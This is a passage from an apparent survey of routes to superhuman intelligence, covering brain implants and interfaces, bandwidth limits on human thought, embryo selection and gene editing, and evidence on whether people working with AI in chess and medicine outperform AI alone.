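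Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) tried a simpler method with 25 patients who were learning lists of words. A program monitored each patient's brain activity and stimulated the side of the brain only when it detected a pattern that usually came before forgetting a word. Recall rose by about 15%, so someone who normally remembered four words from a list of twelve would remember four or five.

Stimulation can also make memory worse. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients without timing the stimulation to their brain activity, and the patients remembered less. Brent Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of image in 14 patients. Performance changed in about 22% of cases, improving in some and worsening in others.

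These experiments show that an implant can help a brain store what the person has just seen. But people with epilepsy often have poor memories, so the 37% gain may come mostly from repairing a deficit, and a healthy person might gain much less. Like a drug that corrects a shortage, an implant that corrects lapses of memory can't produce further gains once those lapses are corrected.

Adding knowledge that the person has never learned would be a much larger step, because brains don't store knowledge in a standard format. As *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's argument, each brain represents concepts in its own way, so a pattern copied from one person would probably mean nothing in another. The amount of data wouldn't be an obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised at record speed, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which Vinge's million bits a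 second could deliver in about nine hours.

Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Someone else would still have to practise, although stimulation might help them learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could one day write facts or abstract concepts into the brain, which would matter more for research than physical skills.

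### The case for merging with AI

Advocates of merging mostly expect AI to supply the added intelligence, with the implant connecting it to the brain. Ray Kurzweil, who has the most ambitious version, predicts that tiny devices will link people's brains to computers in the 2030s, and that by 2045 the combination will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold. The biological part would change little while the digital part grew with computing power, much like the extra layer of cortex that Brin imagined.

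In September 2026 Kurzweil became product and vision adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to build such an interface (Subsense, 2026). Its device is meant to read brain signals and eventually write them too. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a system that would get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose instead of by surgery. According to *Subsense* (Chowdhry, 2026), the company is starting with medical uses such as Parkinson's disease and later wants to offer consumers a way to communicate with AI. Kurzweil's move shows that he takes the approach seriously, but it isn't evidence that nanoparticles can match the signals from an implanted electrode.

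Musk argues that brain-computer interfaces would help people keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is "to create a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people can live in symbiosis with AI. He thinks people can't communicate fast enough through their fingers. If that is what limits them, a direct connection should let them use much more of what an AI can do.

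Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that merging with AI may be necessary for survival. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. Altman uses "merge" to mean anything from a close friendship with a chatbot to uploading, which would replace the brain altogether. Torres objects that the rich would never let most people join them.

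*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026) combines the arguments of Musk and Altman. Pugnet argues that AI is improving faster than people's ability to direct it through keyboards and screens, and expects people to lose control of it unless brain-computer interfaces let them exchange information with it faster. In this view, controlling AI from outside might work for a few years, but only integrating with it would work in the long run.

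Musk and Pugnet both assume that the connection between a person and a machine is what most limits how fast they can exchange information. If the brain handles information even more slowly than the connection carries it, a better connection will make little difference.

### Bostrom's three objections

Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. *SRG 4* summarises three reasons: the interfaces carry health risks, our existing senses and muscles already work well, and something else in the brain would probably limit the gains.

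Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and an implant can shift or stop working. Most of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out of position within weeks, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to recover the lost performance. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such risks to work or talk again, but a healthy person would need a large benefit in return. The risks also slow the development of new hardware. The main measure in Neuralink's speech trial is the number of medical problems in the year after surgery, so testing each new design in a similar way would take at least a year. Devices like Synchron's and Subsense's might eventually avoid many of these problems.

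The objection about existing senses is harder to answer. Healthy people can already read a screen with their eyes, and a great deal of brain tissue is devoted to interpreting what they see. They can also control a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second. Neuralink's record is about 13% above the top of that range, and using its interface requires brain surgery. Interfaces work so well for patients because they bypass damage that healthy people don't have.

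The last objection would matter even if the surgery were safe and the connection perfect. Zheng and Meister have since quantified it.

### Ten bits a second

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates that a person's behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, whatever the person is doing. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit. The exact force of each keystroke doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

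| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The Rubik's cube is the most useful case for judging Musk's argument, because it largely removes finger speed as a limit. In blindfold contests, the player studies the cube and then solves it without looking. One champion needed 5.5 seconds to take in an arrangement that contains 65 bits of information. Studying the cube took about as long as solving it, when it should have been far quicker if slow fingers were the problem.

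The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. The entries in the table differ by a factor of nine, and the same paper gives 13 bits a second for speech after allowing for how predictable English is. But the senses take in about a billion bits a second, so even 45 is tiny by comparison.

Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could do as well with a telephone. Neuralink's 11.3 bits a second fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, because users of the cursor have to find and reach one target at a time, and the electrodes sample a very small part of the brain.

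Critics have questioned whether 10 bits a second captures everything that matters. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in the New York Times (2024), thinks the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk or trip. Paradromics raises the same doubt and calculates that describing a person's posture takes 465 bits a second, if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times a second.

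That number is too high for what people actually do, because joints move together and rarely jump between positions. But the general point is right, and it matters for controlling a robot body. It matters much less for superhuman intelligence, because people don't use their sense of balance to do research. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Advocates of merging could reply, more promisingly, that people may think faster than they can express their thoughts. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and Jiang calls the speed of any hidden stream of plans or ideas an open question. A mathematician might also think for a week and then announce one bit, that a conjecture is true, so the number of bits a person produces is a poor measure of the thinking behind them.

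But a decoder that read more of this activity would also pick up much that the person didn't mean. Jiang points out that the brain may prepare a word as one of several candidates and then reject it, or prepare a movement and cancel it. The user still has to decide which decoded thoughts to stand by. More electrodes can make a decoder more accurate and help it predict what the user wants, but eventually the limit becomes how fast the user can choose.

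Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. Nobody knows why they can't. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that neural engineering may never get past the speed limit on conscious thought. He may be too pessimistic, since an unexplained limit could turn out to be removable. But removing it would require changing how the brain works as well as connecting to it.

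### When part of the work stays in the brain

Suppose that a share *f* of some work must pass through an unchanged brain, and that a machine does everything else *s* times as fast as the person would have done it. The whole job then speeds up by

*1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)*

As with Thorstad's bottlenecks, this cannot exceed *1/f*, however fast the machine is. The table applies the formula to a project that would take one person 1,000 hours.

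| Share left to the brain | Hours of human thought | Speed-up with a machine 100 times faster | With a machine 10,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If the brain still does 10% of the work, a machine 100 times as fast as the person speeds up the whole task by a factor of 9.2, which is close to the maximum possible. Making the machine another 100 times faster raises that factor only to 10.

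A better interface shortens only the part of those 100 hours spent on communication. Suppose the person spends 20 of them typing and reading, and 80 making judgements. An implant that made communication instantaneous would cut the total to 80 hours and raise the limit from 10 to 12.5. That gain would be valuable, but it could happen only once. If judgement is most of the human share, the merged person would soon need a better brain to improve further.

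Runaway growth would still be possible if *f* kept falling, because the limit doubles each time *f* halves. After ten halvings from 10%, the limit would be about 10,000, and the person would contribute about six minutes to a project that once took 1,000 hours. If Kurzweil's millionfold gain were a gain in speed, the brain would have less than 0.03 seconds to contribute to a job that now takes eight hours.

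At that point "enhanced human" is a doubtful description, and one test is what would happen if the person dropped out. If the brain does half of the work, the project stops until someone can take over its share. If the brain does only a thousandth and the machine is 10,000 times as fast as the brain, the person accounts for about 91% of the time the project takes. A machine that could make the remaining decisions itself would then finish in about one eleventh of the time. A competitor gains more by leaving the person out as the machine gets faster.

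A person who does only a small share of the work can still play an important part. In six minutes, they can choose a goal or reject a plan they find repugnant. If they understood what they were approving, they would be in charge in the way a company's owner is. But most of the intelligence and nearly all the growth would be in the machine, and the person could give the same instructions through a screen.

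Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues for a similar limit by asking which decisions would still be the user's own. Kitamura assumes that a person's consent is valid only if the brain itself does the thinking behind it. A machine can prepare the decision, but the brain can handle only so much information from the machine, which limits the capacity for valid consent however powerful the implant becomes. The conclusion depends on this assumption, and someone who regards the implant as part of themselves would reject it.

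Kitamura proposes to raise the cap by adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, at some risk to the user's sense of identity. In the model, this extra tissue can grow without limit, but there is no account of how to connect it or teach it anything. Its neurons would also fire no faster than the ones in the skull, so a larger brain might make better decisions but not necessarily faster ones.

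## Genetic and other biological enhancement

Biological enhancement would change the brain itself or produce people who grow better brains. It might therefore raise the limits that implants run into, since an implant leaves the brain much as it was. Embryo selection is the only genetic method on sale so far.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

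1. Doctors collect a woman's eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory.
2. A few days later they take some cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads the DNA at places where people commonly differ.
3. A computer gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.
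4. Doctors implant the embryo with the highest score, and try the next one if the pregnancy fails.

The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

*gain = i × 15 × r ÷ √2*

Here *i* is the selection intensity, which is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws from a bell curve usually lies above the average. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The correlation between the score and IQ is *r*, and its square is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The formula includes √2 because siblings have only half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population.

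With ten embryos, *i* is 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.10 ÷ √2, or about 5 IQ points. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

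Both ways of increasing the gain have diminishing returns. Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, as does using a score that explains four times as much variance.

### Estimates and company claims

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos by combining the DNA of real people and found a gain of about 3 points when choosing from ten, or 2.5 from the five that a typical round of IVF produces. Most of the difference comes from how well the genetic score used to rank the embryos predicts IQ. Shulman and Bostrom's figure requires a score that explains half the variance in IQ, while Karavani and colleagues' score explained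 4.3%. Even with the better score, Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

Scores have improved since 2019, but a score that predicts well among strangers can still be of little use for choosing between embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 review of the companies, explains that some early scores partly picked up variants common in well-off ethnic groups. Embryos from the same parents don't differ in this way, so researchers have to test a score on siblings.

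Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, evaluated its genetic score for cognitive ability in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), using 4,642 pairs of siblings from a British database and 736 American pairs. Within families, the score had a correlation of about 0.45 with general ability. That means it explains about 20% of the variance, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 7 IQ points on average. The British volunteers had taken a test of only 13 questions, so the researchers corrected for the noise in their results. Without the correction, the correlation is about 0.36 and the gain a little under 6 points. The correction is reasonable, because genes can't affect somebody's luck on the day of the test. But Herasight kept the details of its score secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

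Its competitor Nucleus Genomics advertises a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. This is the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company estimates that the highest-scoring embryo would be 7.2 points above an average one.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev assumes that a score based on common variants could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families, and calculates that selecting from ten embryos would gain at most 6 points. The same person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart. Herasight's uncorrected result, about 13% of the variance, is just under Gusev's 14% limit, so the two sides disagree more about the correction for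 noise than about the data.

All these figures are averages, and individual children would vary widely. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and there is about a one-in-four chance that the child will be below average. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

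Many embryos also fail before birth, including some of the best. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would gain 3 points. The estimate falls to between 0.4 and 0.7 points after allowing for how many eggs real patients produced and for losses in freezing, implantation and pregnancy. Better scores would raise these gains but would not prevent the losses.

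Nobody has yet tested the predictions on adults who came from selected embryos. Branwen dates the first birth after polygenic screening to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is about six. Carmi Lab warns that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a greater risk of autism and anorexia, but Herasight found no substantial side effects of this kind. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a clinical service.

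### Many generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would repeat embryo selection over several generations without waiting for children to grow up. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into stem cells, turn those into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and select again. Only embryos from the last round would become children. *In vitro eugenics* (Sparrow, 2013) describes this as deliberately breeding human beings in the laboratory.

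Branwen thinks a dozen or so rounds could add many standard deviations, perhaps within a year. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives a simple calculation for a related method, selection during the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so they correlate with IQ at a third or more. If a laboratory could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations, IQ should rise by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

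The score needed for this already exists, but researchers can't yet reliably make human eggs from stem cells, though they have made mouse eggs this way. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm need the right marks for a baby to develop normally, and nobody fully understands how to put them there. Branwen writes that the method can only combine variants the original donors had, and that the first embryos might cost $1 million to $100 million.

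Even if iterated embryo selection works, it doesn't shorten the feedback loop very much, because a dozen rounds in a year would still produce only one generation of researchers. The embryos in the intermediate rounds never grow into people who could improve the method. They also can't take IQ tests, so every round relies on the same genetic score.

Embryo editing would change the variants directly, with a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. It could add rare variants that neither parent has, but each edit would have very little effect and might damage the DNA elsewhere. Editors also need to know which variants affect the brain, whereas a score can use nearby variants that have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with the ones that do. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, quoted in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*,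 thinks making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

### How far IQ can be extrapolated

The physicist Stephen Hsu has suggested that a person with the best version of every relevant variant might have an IQ above 1,000. His reasoning resembles counting heads in 10,000 coin tosses, where each head is a favourable variant. The average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation is 50, so all heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. By analogy, a person with every favourable variant could be far more intelligent than anyone who has lived. Each variant would add only about 0.2 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would take about 75 correct edits.

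*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), a biologist's reply, dismisses Hsu's argument as convincing only to the naive. His sum does assume that the effects of variants keep adding up. Researchers estimated each variant's effect in people with an ordinary mix of the others, and a change that helps an ordinary brain might do nothing, or cause harm, in a brain with thousands of changes in the same direction. However, breeders have taken farm animals far outside their original range by adding up small effects. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, though many have trouble walking. Hsu is probably right that there is room above the present range, but the figure of 1,000 means very little.

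Part of the problem is that IQ is a ranking. Test makers give a test to a couple of thousand people and assign 145 to the level that about one person in 740 reaches. Such a sample contains perhaps three people at that level and almost certainly nobody at 175, a level that one person in 3.5 million reaches. Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 800 billion would reach that by chance, so probably nobody ever has.

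Within the range that tests can measure, more intelligence seems to keep helping. A study by Robertson and others, cited in *SRG 4*, found that test results predict differences in career success even among students in the top 1% for mathematical ability. This gives good reason to expect someone with an IQ of 160 to do better research, on average, than someone with an IQ of 145. But we can't infer from it what someone at 205 could do, or whether ten such people would achieve more than a thousand at 160.

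Cloning would avoid most of this guesswork, because it copies a set of genes that has already produced an exceptional person. Branwen estimates that clones of the most able donors would average three to four standard deviations above the norm. But a clone's genes are no better than the donor's, so repeating the process would bring no further gains.

### Changing adult brains

Gene editing in adults would be much more useful for a feedback loop, because the people who improved the method could benefit from it themselves. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes act only while the brain is developing. The edits would also miss many cells, and the editing tools can damage DNA. There is not yet a good way to deliver the edits throughout a living brain.

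Another idea in Benson-Tilsen's overview is to transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into the brain. Nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality or make them connect usefully. A hundred million neurons would add only about 0.1% to the brain's total, and thinking may depend more on communication between distant parts of the brain than on the number of cells.

Drugs are much easier to try, but their effects are small. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults who weren't short of sleep. Performance on cognitive tests improved by 0.12 standard deviations with modafinil and 0.21 with methylphenidate, while amphetamine had no clear effect. These gains would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ scale, and they last only while the drug is active. *SRG 4* reports that Branwen wouldn't be surprised by a gain of 3 points from creatine, a cheap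 food supplement.

Stimulating the brain from outside the skull looks no better. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of weak electric current and found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking, though critics disputed their method. Benson-Tilsen expects magnetic stimulation, at best, to remove some obstacles to thinking without raising a person's peak ability.

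### Pearce's biological explosion

The philosopher David Pearce accepts that changing embryos is too slow for runaway growth. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expected gains from this method to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He thought a biological explosion would come from adults who edit their own genomes. Unlike the effects of a drug, edits last and can accumulate, and each edit that made someone cleverer could help them design the next. Easy-to-use software would let non-geneticists do this, and AI would simulate combinations of edits before anyone tried them.

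This is probably the best version of the argument for human enhancement, because it removes the 25-year wait between generations that slows enhancement through children. Edits would still need testing, and Pearce conceded that proper trials would take decades and may be impossible to control well because nearly everyone's genes are unique. He expected "biohackers" to experiment on themselves without waiting for approval.

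Self-experiments would be a very poor way to find small improvements. If a person's score typically changes by 8 points between two tests, one person's results would not reveal an edit worth 0.2 points. Detecting it would take roughly 10,000 people tested before and after. A biohacker could notice the combined effect of 75 good edits, but could not tell which had helped or which were slowly doing harm. Simulation could solve this only if it accurately predicted how a changed gene affects a whole brain, and an AI that could do that would be doing most of the research.

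As an example of the difficulty, Pearce describes mice with extra copies of one gene, which learn faster but also feel more pain. A person who made the same change might add another to dull the pain, and then have to deal with the effects of that one. Benson-Tilsen discusses a general reason for such trade-offs, known as Algernon's law. Simple changes that improve brains without drawbacks are probably rare, because evolution would probably have made them already. There are exceptions, since people now have plenty of food and a brain that burns more energy is no longer a serious handicap.

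Robin Hanson's doubt about augmentation resembles Benthall's about software, in that both expect the easy gains to come first and then run out. In their published debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves the tools it uses to improve its tools and plans to take over most industries. Hanson asks what could convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Many firms already use their own products to make better ones, and none has grown the way UberTool plans to.

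Genetics fits Hanson's argument only partly. If thousands of variants have similar small effects, the five-hundredth edit could help nearly as much as the first, so the supply of improvements would last a long time. Learning more about the variants, however, has diminishing returns. Going from a score that explains 5% of the variance to one that explains 20% doubles the gain from selection, but going from 20% to 50% multiplies it by only 1.6. Pearce's argument depends on each round making the next one faster, and a large supply of equally small edits doesn't have that effect.

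### What would follow success

The number of exceptional people depends heavily on the size of the IQ gain. The table shows how many to expect among 100,000 births, assuming that IQ follows the same bell curve at the extremes and that it varies as much among enhanced children as among others.

| Children | IQ above 145 | Above 175 | Above 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 135 | 0.03 | Almost none |
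| Average raised by 7 points | 570 | 0.3 | Almost none |
| Average raised by 50 points | 63,000 | 4,800 | 12 |

About 100,000 babies a year are now born after IVF in the United States. If all of them gained the full 7 IQ points, about 435 more people born each year would have IQs above 145. The country's 3.6 million annual births already include about 4,900 such people, so the increase would be about 9%. That could be valuable for science, but it wouldn't produce minds beyond the existing range.

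Demand for embryo screening could grow. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 1,467 Americans in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When choosing between two embryos, respondents avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But screening requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant, and Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use it.

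Iterated selection would make a much bigger difference. If it works as Benson-Tilsen hopes, and 1,000 children a year are born with the 50-point gain starting in 2040, about 48 of them each year would have an IQ above 175, compared with roughly one among all the country's ordinary births. The first of these 48 would start research around 2065, and by 2075 nearly 500 people from this group would be researchers. A child with an IQ above 205 would be born about once every eight years.

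These researchers could probably speed up parts of the next round. They might find safer ways to make eggs or better ways to edit many genes at once, and they could improve the statistics behind the scores. They would still need DNA and test results from very large numbers of people, and they would have to wait to see how new combinations of genes turned out. But the first children could take tests at ten, and ordinary scientists could use those results too, so the second round might improve well before the enhanced children had done any research.

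A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Benson-Tilsen, who wants highly able people mainly to deal with the dangers of AI, accepts that the baby must grow up first but thinks there is probably enough time. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* calls the opposite view a very common objection, because many people expect AI with general human abilities within a decade or two. If they are right, the first enhanced generation will still be at school when such AI arrives.

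## People working with AI compared with AI working alone

People can work with an AI now, without waiting for a generation of children to grow up. Most intelligence amplification (IA) so far consists of people using computers, so anyone can use this kind of IA to test Vinge's claim that IA is an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70% of cases right, an AI gets 90%, and the doctor using the AI gets 85%. The AI has raised the doctor's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the two are not complementary, because patients would do better if the doctor left the decision to the AI.

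### Human-computer chess teams

In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wondered how much work had been done on what a person and a program could do together. Garry Kasparov tried the idea in León, Spain, in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could each consult a computer during play. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

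In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers. Although they were much weaker players than the grandmasters, they were much better at getting the programs to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

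People working with chess programs continued to improve on the programs' play for years after a machine had beaten the world champion. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, although these totals aren't adjusted for how many of each took part.

The advantage then faded, and nobody can give an exact date. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time. The best programs now have ratings hundreds of points above any person's. A player rated 700 points below an opponent should expect fewer than two points from 100 games, so a person who overrules the program is usually making a mistake. (The ratings come from separate pools of players, which makes the size of the gap uncertain.)

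Correspondence chess gives some further evidence, because its players may use programs and have days to think about each move. Nearly all top-level games are now draws. If skilled people could still improve on the programs' moves, some of them should win more often. But chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, which would leave little for a person or a better program to add.

### The average over many tasks

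Chess is only one game, with an unusually clear result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for complementarity, which they call synergy, in a much wider range of work. They searched 5,126 papers for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well the person and the AI each performed alone and how well they performed together. They found 106 such experiments, which gave 370 results. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

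The pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would outscore about 74% of people without AI. But the pairs fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever partner was better alone. The size and direction of this difference varied with the partners and the task:

| Type of experiment | Pair compared with the better partner (*g*) |
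|---|---|
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19, which could be chance |
| Person and AI given separate parts of the task in advance | +0.22, from only three experiments; could be chance |

In one set of experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who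 can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no sound basis for overruling the AI.

Most of the AI in these experiments was an older kind that sorts or predicts but doesn't write. The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that pairs beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether this loss is really larger than the one in 2024.

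AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers are probably wrong. Still, the analysis reproduced the earlier pattern with almost entirely different studies. It also found that a person and an AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

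These experiments may not be a fair test of the kind of IA Vinge proposed. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Vinge had complained in 1993 that decision-support systems might be too "oracular", and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. Some of the recent medical trials come closer to what he wanted.

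### Doctors with and without AI

Those trials followed a surprising result from 2024, when Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, the median score was 74% for doctors with ordinary reference materials and 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

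Doctors gained more in a later trial, which asked 92 of them how to manage patients' care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They customised GPT-4 so that it gave its own assessment of a case, compared this with the doctor's, and wrote a synthesis that criticised both. The 70 doctors scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results, though the abstract gives 90%. The difference between the AI alone and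 doctors working with it could be due to chance, especially as the AI's score rests on only 30 answers, so adding a doctor might have helped or hurt slightly.

When the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent assessment seemed to lean towards them, which would make it much less useful as a second opinion. This flaw in the design may be hard to avoid.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that doctors and AI could complement each other. The project tests AI on real questions from general doctors to specialists. In a randomised study that the project later added, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone. Their conversations with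 the AI averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had included these, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and the AI's.

That calculation shows that each side's recommendations included things the other side missed. It exaggerates what a real team could achieve, because it uses an expert panel's ratings to pick out the AI's good recommendations, while a doctor with a patient has to work out which ones are good. Wu and colleagues also found that general-purpose AI models did better when several worked together, so some of the benefit of a second opinion is available without a person.

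The widest gap between doctors and AI appears in a *Science* study that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced in October. Most medical AI receives all the facts of a case at once, but Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has to find them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of experts, which chooses questions and tests step by step and revises its theories as results come in.

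EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

Microsoft did not test doctors using the system, so its study can't show whether they would do better than the AI alone. It also compared the AI with individual general doctors, who in practice would send such unusual patients to specialists. All the cases were simulations, and Microsoft did not measure whether patients would have recovered faster or lived longer. It plans a study at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with doctors' independent ones. That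 study would avoid the problem of simulation but, as described, would still not test doctors using the system.

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, difficult written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
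| Everett and colleagues, similar cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| OpenAI model, emergency cases | 55% | Not tested | 67% |
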